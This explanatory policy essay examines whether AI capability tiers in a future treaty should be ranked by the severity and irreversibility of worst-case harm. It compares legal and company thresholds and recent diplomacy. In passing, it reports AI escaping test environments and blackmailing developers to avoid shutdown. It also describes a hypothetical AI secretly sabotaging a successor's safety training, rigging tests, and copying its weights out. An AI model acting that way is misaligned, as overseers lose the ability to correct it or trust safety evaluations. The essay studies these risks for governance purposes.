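# Severity and irreversibility of worst-case harm as a basis for AI capability tiers

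## What capability tiers are and what they can be ranked by

A capability tier is a group of AI capabilities that all carry the same legal or safety duties. International agreements on chemicals, narcotic drugs and endangered species already sort what they regulate into such groups, with strict duties for some and light duties for others. A future agreement on AI could sort AI capabilities the same way, and its drafters would have to decide what to rank them by. One candidate is the severity of the worst harm a capability could enable, together with how far anyone could undo it. The main alternatives are the likelihood of harm and the commercial value of the capability.

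### Capabilities, thresholds, tiers and schedules

A capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, given suitable tools and access. The definition includes tools and access because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to break into a company's network if given a command line and several days to work.

Capabilities also come in degrees. One system can answer examination questions about viruses, while another can lead an untrained person through growing one. A capability threshold is the described level of ability at which a system enters a tier, and the description must be precise enough for two teams of testers to reach the same verdict on the same system. In September 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that defines "Super Intelligence" to mean the same as "artificial intelligence". Under that definition the term covers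 every AI system, so it cannot mark the level at which closer checks begin. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others already used "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes humans in all areas, a level that current systems have not reached.

A schedule is a list annexed to a treaty that sorts items into classes with different duties and can be revised more easily than the treaty itself. A listing criterion is the test an item must meet to go on the list. For example, Appendix I of the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species lists species that face extinction and that trade affects or may affect, and the parties ban nearly all commercial trade in them. Appendix II lists species that could face extinction if trade were uncontrolled, and exporters of those need a permit. The listing criterion is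 the danger to the species, regardless of the price of products such as ivory.

The same convention shows why drafters put such lists in an annex. At a regular conference of the parties, two thirds of the states present and voting can move a species from one appendix to another, and the change takes effect 90 days later for every party that has not lodged a reservation. An amendment to the body of the convention takes effect only after enough states have ratified it. The amendment that lets regional organisations such as the European Union join was adopted in 1983 and came into force in 2013. AI capabilities change within months, so a treaty that fixed its thresholds in the main text would be out of date before it took effect.

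A single set of duties for every AI system would be simpler than capability tiers, but it would be either too strict for translation software or too light for a system that could help someone make a nerve agent. Tiers also direct scarce inspectors and testers to where they matter most. In a three-tier treaty, states might forbid anyone to build or release systems in the top tier; require notification, outside testing and protection against theft in the middle tier; and leave the bottom tier to ordinary law. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules that work roughly like this, and several AI companies have written their own tiers into voluntary safety frameworks.

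### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

Arguments about ranking often go wrong because people use "danger" and "risk" for several things. With a gas cooker, the gas is the hazard, meaning the thing that could do harm. Likelihood is the chance that a particular harm happens in a given period. A cook may burn a finger every few months, while an explosion that kills the household happens in a tiny fraction of kitchens in any year. Severity is the size of a harm if it happens, so the explosion is equally severe however rare it is. Risk combines likelihood and severity, commonly as expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

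Precautions can reduce either the likelihood of harm or its severity. A valve that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out makes an explosion less likely but no less deadly. Most safeguards on AI systems work the same way. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or screening what its users ask, lowers the chance that the capability leads to harm but does little to limit the harm if someone gets past these safeguards. A tier based on likelihood would therefore change whenever a company improved its filters or an attacker found a way around them, whereas a tier based on severity would mostly stay the same. Filters would count as one way to meet the requirements of a severity-based tier. Some measures, such as vaccine stockpiles, do reduce severity, but they are usually outside the AI system and the developer's control.

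### Three ways to rank, and one pair of capabilities

Severity-first ranking orders capabilities by the severity and irreversibility of their plausible worst case. Likelihood serves only as a minimum threshold or a tie-breaker. The plausible worst case is the most severe outcome that someone can link to the capability by describing a specific causal pathway. Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm, or a step towards it, cannot be undone with feasible resources or in a useful time.

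Ranking by likelihood or expected harm depends directly on how probable the harm is. Motor insurers and road engineers have good reason to work this way because they have decades of accident records.

Ranking capabilities by commercial value reflects what a restriction would cost rather than the harm a capability could do, so the capabilities with the largest legitimate market get the lightest duties. Few people would defend this as a safety principle, but it enters negotiations because states resist limits on what they hope to sell or use, and poorer states fear that controls will deny them access. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

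Two capabilities are enough to show that the three rules give different results. Suppose one AI system can guide laboratory work on viruses, and another can clone a person's voice from a short recording. The figures below are invented, and they express both deaths and losses in money, which is contested.

| | Guiding laboratory work on viruses | Cloning a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible worst case | A pandemic: $10 trillion | A record year of fraud: $20 billion |
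| Likelihood | 1 in 10,000 a year | Ordinary fraud of $5 billion, nearly certain every year |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | About $5 billion |
| Legitimate market per year | $50 billion, mostly drugs and vaccines | $2 billion, mostly dubbing and speech aids |

Ranking by severity puts the laboratory capability in the stricter tier, because its worst-case harm is 500 times as great. Ranking by irreversibility does the same, because deaths are permanent while banks can refund stolen money. Ranking by expected harm puts voice cloning in the stricter tier, because its expected harm is five times as great. Ranking by commercial value also puts voice cloning there, because restricting it would cost little.

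The laboratory capability ranks above voice cloning by expected harm only if the yearly chance of the pandemic is above 1 in 2,000, and no accident record exists that could show whether it is. The ranking by severity would stay the same even if either worst-case estimate were wrong by a factor of 100. But it doesn't account for how likely each harm is, so two equally severe catastrophes with odds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million rank equally unless the minimum filter removes the less likely one.

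### International action in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty sorts AI capabilities into schedules. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list capabilities. Researchers have drafted stricter treaties, but no state has signed them. Several declarations that governments issued in autumn 2026 rely on a ranking of capabilities but do not provide one.

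*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, is the nearest thing to official language on thresholds. In it, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not name any thresholds or a method for choosing them. Neither the United States nor China had signed it when it was published.

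António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has come close to the idea behind capability tiers. On 16 September, he called for a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems may need stronger safeguards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At the Barbados summit on 23 November, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A starting point could be agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that states need common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua's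 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Matching safeguards to risks requires some way of ranking the risks, and Guterres did not propose one. That task will pass to his successor, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is more detailed. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The text, which the Dutch government released as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), emphasises misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worst cases in these areas are very severe, so the choice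 of subjects already leans towards severity. But the text sets no common risk limits, tiers or deadlines. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but each can still decide what is proportionate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept changing. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version from the following day lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither version includes the United States or China.

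Britain wants to carry the work into the G20, the group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the UK Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
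- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan does not say which capabilities should trigger the heavier of these duties. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, listed the obstacles to the compact: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology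 companies and a very tight timetable.

American opposition is the largest of these. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. At the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance". The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents the same month, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). When the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi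 calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's objection is an argument from commercial value, and anyone drafting a schedule would have to answer it.

Others want outright prohibitions, or red lines. In a tier system, a red line is the threshold of a top tier where the required response is to stop. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on 7 September for states to agree on such lines. As an example, he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that both have precedents, including an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Türk's line is based on behaviour, which makes it fairly easy to apply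 after the event. But it treats an escape that causes a nuisance the same as one that causes a disaster, and it applies only once a system has already misbehaved.

Ranking by severity would separate those two escapes, and could in principle do so before either happened. Whether it can depends on two questions. The first is how to treat unlikely catastrophes, where severity and expected harm rank capabilities in opposite orders and nobody has good figures for the probability. The second is how to judge capabilities that do not yet exist. If nobody can undo the harm, states have to list the capability before any system has it, when there is nothing to test.

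## How the severity of a harm is measured

Drafters cannot answer either question without a unit for comparing the size of harms. The units in use are deaths, serious injuries, money, the number of countries affected and, less often, damage to institutions.

### What each unit leaves out

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, and a death means the same in every country. But a count of deaths gives zero for an attack that blinds a thousand people but kills no one. Most cut-offs therefore add the dead and the badly injured together, so 60 people with lasting injuries count the same as 60 dead. Health statisticians use a finer method that separates injuries by severity. The World Health Organization gives each illness or injury a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death, and multiplies it by the years people live with the condition. At a weight of 0.2,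 someone who lives with an injury for 50 years loses the equivalent of 10 years of life, while someone who dies 50 years early loses all 50. AI laws and company policies have so far used the simpler total of deaths and injuries.

Measuring harm in money captures much of what a death count misses, such as wrecked power stations and stolen savings. It also makes harm to rich places look larger. A billion dollars is roughly a seventh of a year's output in Barbados and less than half an hour's in the United States, so a loss that ruins a small state could fall below a treaty threshold set at the same dollar figure for every country.

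The number of countries affected measures how far a harm spreads, and is a better guide to which governments need a warning than to how severe the harm is. Under EU rules on computer failures in finance, reaching two or more member states is one of the tests for a "major" incident, as Gomez, Ball and colleagues note in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). But a brief outage at a popular website can affect a hundred countries, while a nerve-agent attack that kills 5,000 people may affect only one.

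Damage to institutions has no natural unit, so people grade it using descriptions. On an older scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, the "severe" grade covers both the death of a small number of people and significant political disruption across a region or country. The definition includes no reason for giving these the same grade. The grade also covers events that nearly happened, so it doesn't distinguish actual harm from near misses.

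### Cut-offs in law and company policy

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

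The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, uses California's figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to harm to 100 or more people, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

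OpenAI uses a much higher bar for its own safety decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no general numerical threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents.

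| | People killed or badly injured | Money | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident, from listed kinds of model behaviour |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident, from listed kinds of model behaviour |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
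| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No number | No number | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, as examples |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's for people and 200 times as high for money. The two thresholds also imply different exchange rates between casualties and money. One casualty is equivalent to $20 million of damage under California's figures and $100 million under OpenAI's. The legislators and the company may not have intended to set an exchange rate, but any threshold that joins a number of casualties to a sum of money with "or" implies one.

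Many events would meet some of these thresholds but not others. A chemical attack that killed 200 people with a model's expert help would meet the thresholds in both state laws but not OpenAI's. US officials estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. If an AI system launched such an attack on its own, the damage could meet the state laws' monetary thresholds, provided courts treated lost business as damage to property, but it would be only a twentieth of OpenAI's figure. A pandemic that killed millions would meet every threshold in the table. The frauds that AI has helped with so far fall far below all of them. One of the best known, a $25.6 million scam that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites, is about a fortieth of California's monetary threshold.

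Under the state laws, a harm that meets the numerical threshold counts only if the model also did something on a list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's list covers giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of a developer or user. Sixty deaths caused by a faulty medical chatbot would not count, because medical errors are not on the list.

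Some thresholds are lower still. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on China's emergency planning, treats an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death makes an incident "serious".

OpenAI uses two thresholds for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A duty to write a report should apply at a lower threshold than a duty to stop development, so a treaty that attaches different duties to different tiers will need more than one threshold.

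### Why scales have several levels, often ten times apart

A single cut-off sorts harms into two groups. If the cut-off is 50 deaths, an explosion that kills 60 people and a war that kills everyone are in the same group, so the cut-off cannot be used to rank them by severity.

The harms in question range from one death to more than 8 billion. Scales that cover such a wide range usually make each level a fixed multiple of the one below. Each step on the earthquake magnitude scale represents ten times the ground motion, and each level of the international scale for nuclear accidents is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. On a tenfold scale of deaths, the level depends on the number of digits in the death toll. Evenly spaced levels do not work over this range, because levels 1,000 deaths apart would number more than 8 million, and levels a billion deaths apart would put nearly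 every disaster in history in the lowest level.

Tenfold steps also suit rough estimates. Experts may agree that an engineered virus would kill millions of people, even though nobody can say whether it would kill 2 million or 4 million. An estimate of 3,000 deaths, near the middle of the band from 1,000 to 9,999, could be three times too high or too low without changing the level. Hundredfold bands would allow for errors of about ten times in each direction, but they would also put harms that differ more widely at the same level.

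The best-developed scale for AI harms comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. It has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms. The table below shows where four death tolls fall on a tenfold scale and on the MIT scale, and how they compare with the cut-offs. It assumes that the harm comes from a single incident and from a kind of model behaviour that the state laws list.

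| Harm | Tenfold band | MIT level | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 10 to 99 | 3, substantial | Just below | Below | Below |
| 5,000 deaths | 1,000 to 9,999 | 4, severe | Above | Above | Probably below |
| 5 million deaths | 1 million to 9.9 million | 5, catastrophic | Above | Above | Above |
| Extinction, over 8 billion deaths | 1 billion or more | 5, catastrophic | Above | Above | Above |

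Fifty deaths with no serious injuries fall one short of the threshold in both states, because the statutes require "more than" 50. The two Anthropic entries in the middle rows are interpretations of its plain-language definition. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with the consequences of COVID-19, which supports placing 5 million deaths above the threshold, but whether 5,000 deaths would meet it is debatable.

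The MIT scale is too coarse at the top for sorting capabilities. Its fourth level runs from 100 deaths to a million, and its fifth from a million to everyone alive. Extinction would kill about 1,600 times as many people as a disaster with 5 million deaths, yet both get a 5. This hardly matters for grading past incidents, but it matters for a treaty because the argument over the strictest tier is mostly about harms of this size. Extinction would also prevent every later generation and leave nobody to rebuild, so many people think the death count understates how bad it would be. A separate top level for extinction would let states treat it as worse than other disasters without agreeing on how much worse.

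The money bands, most of which span a factor of 100, have a different fault. Level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so the record year of voice-cloning fraud in the earlier example, at $20 billion, would have no level.

Different types of harm are also hard to compare. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, a ratio of $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, a ratio of $100,000 per death. Mylius, whose work the scale draws on, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a level in one category is not meant to equal the same level in another. But any rule that puts a capability in the top tier if it reaches level 5 "in any category" treats them as equal, so its drafters would have to deliberately set thresholds that are equivalent across categories.

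### A severity test on ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues used the MIT scale in developing rules for when an AI incident in one country should trigger an international response. They kept eight of 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the practice of other industries, and arranged them in a flowchart with three possible outcomes: escalate the incident, send an alert, or discard it.

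Using the flowchart, assessors first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the case is in scope. Three kinds of event are then escalated immediately, even if no one has been harmed yet: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, assessors check whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern and then rate the harm. An incident rated level 4 or 5 in any category is escalated. A lower-rated incident can still be escalated if its harm is spreading across borders or its permanent effects reach other countries, and a serious near miss can lead to an alert.

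Gomez and colleagues applied these steps to ten documented incidents, along with invented variants. Five led to escalation: an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two led to alerts, and three dropped out of the process.

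The severity rating worked poorly for two of the five cases. In one, Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. In the other, OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Under the scale's descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any category, and both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. The team called the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The scale also didn't account for who was hurt. Nearly a tenth of the recovered Grok material showed minors, and this material got the same rating as images of adults.

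The paper is inconsistent on this point. In another passage, the team says the severity test caught the Grok case once they had added the images together, and an appendix rates the chatbot harm at level 4 in aggregate. The rating evidently depends on how assessors add up many small harms, and the scale has no rule for this.

The alerts are more directly relevant to capability tiers. Security researchers found an open database containing about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Moltbook closed the hole within hours, so the actual harm rated 2 or 3. The team judged that the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. Capability tiers have to be based on possible harm rather than the actual harm rated on an incident scale, and in this case the two differ by up to three levels.

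The team discarded three of the ten cases. One was an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement. It would have escalated immediately if AI had helped make the ricin. Another was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations before the shooting, but the team did not count AI among the causes. The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. This was probably the most severe of the ten cases, with an estimated level of 5. The team set it aside as military, even though their written criteria exclude no field.

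One team chose the ten incidents for variety and rated them itself, so the exercise cannot show how often two teams would agree. It was more useful for finding rules that miss serious cases. One such rule, in SB 53, counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only after it leads to death, injury or damage, but a company that knows its model was stolen cannot see what the thief does with it. Other rules apply to each incident separately, so many small harms are never counted together. Some depend on legal phrases that nobody can test quickly, such as the AI Act's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A shorter version of the paper also lists rules written for events with a clear beginning, which are a poor fit for continuous harms.

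### Harms that resist counting

The measured severity of many small harms depends on which ones are added together. Suppose the $5 billion of ordinary voice-cloning fraud in the earlier example consists of 200,000 frauds of $25,000 each. Each fraud is at level 2 on the MIT scale, but together they reach level 4. None comes near the threshold in SB 53, which applies to a single incident. An earlier draft of the bill also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording might have applied to one gang's campaign, but probably not to thousands of unconnected fraudsters.

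Gomez and colleagues add up incidents with a shared cause if they fall within 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause. They found that incidents in the Russian campaign could be too far apart to be counted together this way. A treaty that ranks capabilities has an easier task, because its drafters could add up all the harm that one capability enables in a year. They would still need a baseline, since almost anything a billion people use will do some harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) makes the same point about continuing harms.

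Concentration of power is harder to measure than deaths or property damage. If a small group used AI to take over a government without violence, there might be no deaths and little property damage, so the event would meet none of the numerical tests in the first table. The MIT FutureTech scale, however, puts an authoritarian takeover at level 4 and a worldwide collapse of democracy or a lasting authoritarian "lock-in" at level 5. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could speed up research enough to disrupt the global balance of power. It recommends that developers who pass this threshold show that even their own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

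Damage to public knowledge is similar. The Russian network in the incident study runs more than 280 websites, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time. These figures measure exposure to falsehood, but not how many people believed the claims or what they did as a result. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and sets no levels for it. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had moved political persuasion from its safety framework to its terms of service.

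There are good practical and political reasons to leave such harms out of a schedule. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that physical and financial harms are easier to detect and give more consistent data. When Mylius had an AI model rate reported incidents, spot checks suggested that about one in five ratings differed from a human's by a level or two, more often in the categories that rely on description. A single level on the MIT money scale can mean a hundredfold difference. Politically, one-party states will not sign a text that treats their form of government as a harm, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could call their speech an attack on public knowledge.

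Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, and that the harms they neglect often fall on marginalised groups. A more basic problem is that leaving out harms that are hard to count can make a severity ranking wrong. A lasting dictatorship over much of the world could be among the worst things AI makes possible and one of the hardest to undo, yet a ranking based only on deaths and financial losses could place the capability behind it in the lowest tier.

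The objections about measurement are weaker for the most extreme cases. Assessors will argue over whether a propaganda campaign is at level 2 or level 3, but they would have little trouble recognising the permanent end of elections across a continent. It therefore makes sense to describe a few such outcomes in words alongside the numbers for the top tier, and to leave lesser political and informational harms to national law. Agreeing on that list would still be difficult, because some of the states negotiating it would think it described them.

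## What makes a harm irreversible

A death toll measures the size of a harm, and a criterion of irreversibility is meant to add whether anyone could stop the harm partway or recover from it afterwards. If "irreversible" means only that some loss is permanent, the criterion cannot rank human extinction above a fatal car crash, because every death is permanent.

Environmental lawyers face the same problem, because many treaties and statutes give irreversible harm special treatment. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate grounds for extra care. He advises regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is to pay for the ability to prevent it later, and to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

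Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concedes that any loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. An afternoon of tennis, for example, uses up hours that the player could have spent working. Environmentalists mean a large change for the worse that people cannot undo, or can undo only at very high cost. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but too minor to need a special law. On this reading, irreversibility makes an already serious harm more serious, and it is a matter of degree, because the practical question is usually how much restoration would cost.

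A severity scale already counts each death as a permanent loss, so giving deaths extra weight for being permanent would count that permanence twice. For ranking capabilities, irreversibility is more useful as a measure of what survivors can still do. After a nerve-agent attack that kills 60 people, the authorities can clean the site, arrest the attackers and tighten the law, whereas extinction would leave nobody to respond.

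Sunstein also describes a meaning from environmental ethics, in which a loss is irreversible because the thing lost was unique and no amount of money is equivalent to it. People who mourn a lost species often mean this. His later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) includes losses for which a remedy exists but is not enough, which would fit a death for which the family receives compensation. This meaning explains why money cannot make up for some harms, but it doesn't determine how much a regulator should spend on preventing them.

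### Four things people may be unable to undo

In arguments about AI, "irreversible" can refer to a loss, a process, a release or a step that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

A loss is irreversible if nobody can restore what existed before. Deaths and extinctions are clear cases, unlike a financial loss that a bank can refund.

A process is irreversible if nobody can stop it once it has begun. Stopping a process is a separate problem from restoring what it destroyed. For example, a quarantine can end an outbreak but can't bring back the people who died, and a computer worm may keep spreading for years even though every file it deletes has a backup.

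Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone can copy them and the company cannot delete the copies. Theft of the weights has the same effect. By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. Outsiders who have the weights can also retrain the model, so OpenAI says its testers should try this before any release of weights.

Finally, an action can permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe without harming anyone at the time. For example, an AI system could secretly weaken the safety training of its successor.

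| Case | Can anyone restore the loss? | Can anyone stop the process? | Can anyone recall the AI system? | Does the risk of a later catastrophe stay higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud through a hosted service | Mostly, with refunds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineered virus, made with a hosted model's help | No | Perhaps, with vaccines and quarantine | Yes, but too late | Yes, if others can copy the virus |
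| Published weights of a strong hacking model | No loss yet | No attack yet | No | Until defenders catch up |
| Secret sabotage of a successor's safety training | No loss yet | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, while nobody notices |

In the last two cases, the irreversible step comes before any deaths or financial losses, so a treaty's duties would have to apply before the release or the sabotage.

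### OpenAI's test: "instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI uses irreversibility to help decide which capabilities to monitor most closely. The last of five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* requires an outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains that the severe harms must be either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

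The two halves of the test are joined by "or", so an outcome needs to satisfy only one. The first half covers sudden disasters, even if people can repair the damage. Suppose a cyberattack shut down a country's payment systems and did $300 billion of damage within days, and engineers then restored every account. The attack would pass the test, although little of the damage was permanent. A plausible reason to include such cases is that nobody has time to respond while the harm is happening.

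The second half covers slow disasters that nobody can stop. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus might take months to reach most of its victims, but it would still qualify if no feasible measure could contain it. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI systems that speed up AI research. It calls this risk "potentially irremediable" because capabilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with harmful consequences that are hard to predict.

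Because the test uses "or", it excludes only harms that build up slowly and that people could still remedy. If it used "and", only disasters that are both sudden and beyond remedy would pass, so the cyberattack and the pandemic would both fail. The test therefore filters out manageable harms but does not rank the remaining harms by how permanent they are.

Such a filter can determine whether a framework covers a risk. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI still has to do its part even if a wider response is needed, and objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category.

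A slow harm can also start out remediable and become irremediable. Newspapers can correct a false story, but if years of propaganda destroyed the independent press and the courts, there might be no feasible remedy left. The outcome would then pass the test as irremediable, as would a lasting dictatorship. But assessors who wait for proof that no remedy remains would recognise this only after the remedies were gone.

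OpenAI doesn't say whether a vaccine that stops a pandemic counts as remediation, given that it can't bring back people who have already died. It also doesn't say how much a remedy can cost and still be feasible, or how soon it must work.

OpenAI credits an earlier framework from Meta as a partial source for its criteria. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the same phrase and acknowledges that it leaves out some catastrophic harms that may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, which Meta handles through other safety processes. Yet one of the catastrophic outcomes on Meta's list includes large financial losses from long-running scams. These losses are not instantaneous, and whether they are irremediable depends largely on whether investigators can recover the money before criminals launder it. Meta doesn't explain how this outcome meets the test.

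### Anthropic's wording: higher odds of a later catastrophe

Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can, to a moderate degree, pursue goals on their own and deceive people. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that these systems will not commit such sabotage.

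In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter most inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence used to judge their safety. For example, a system might write part of the next model's training code and help run its safety tests. If it trained the next model to conceal certain behaviour and altered the tests to miss that behaviour, the company would release an unsafe model believing it was safe. That model could then do the same to its own successor.

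Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, probably because a company that discovers the problem can withdraw the model, return to an earlier version and repeat the tests. Whether sabotage is irreversible then depends partly on whether people notice it, and better monitoring can make the same act reversible. Anthropic suggests measures including code review, limits on what AI systems can reach inside a company, and monitoring of their behaviour. But discovery comes too late if the model has already copied its weights to outside computers, and some undetected sabotage ends by chance when a company retires the model.

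The wording would need to be more precise to serve as a listing criterion. Anthropic gives no number for "substantially" and no baseline for "higher". A step that raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would double it but add only a tenth of a percentage point. The wording also requires estimating a change in likelihood, which drafters who rank by severity may be trying to avoid. Testers could avoid part of the difficulty by running trials to measure whether a system can sabotage a realistic project without detection.

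### Degrees of loss of control

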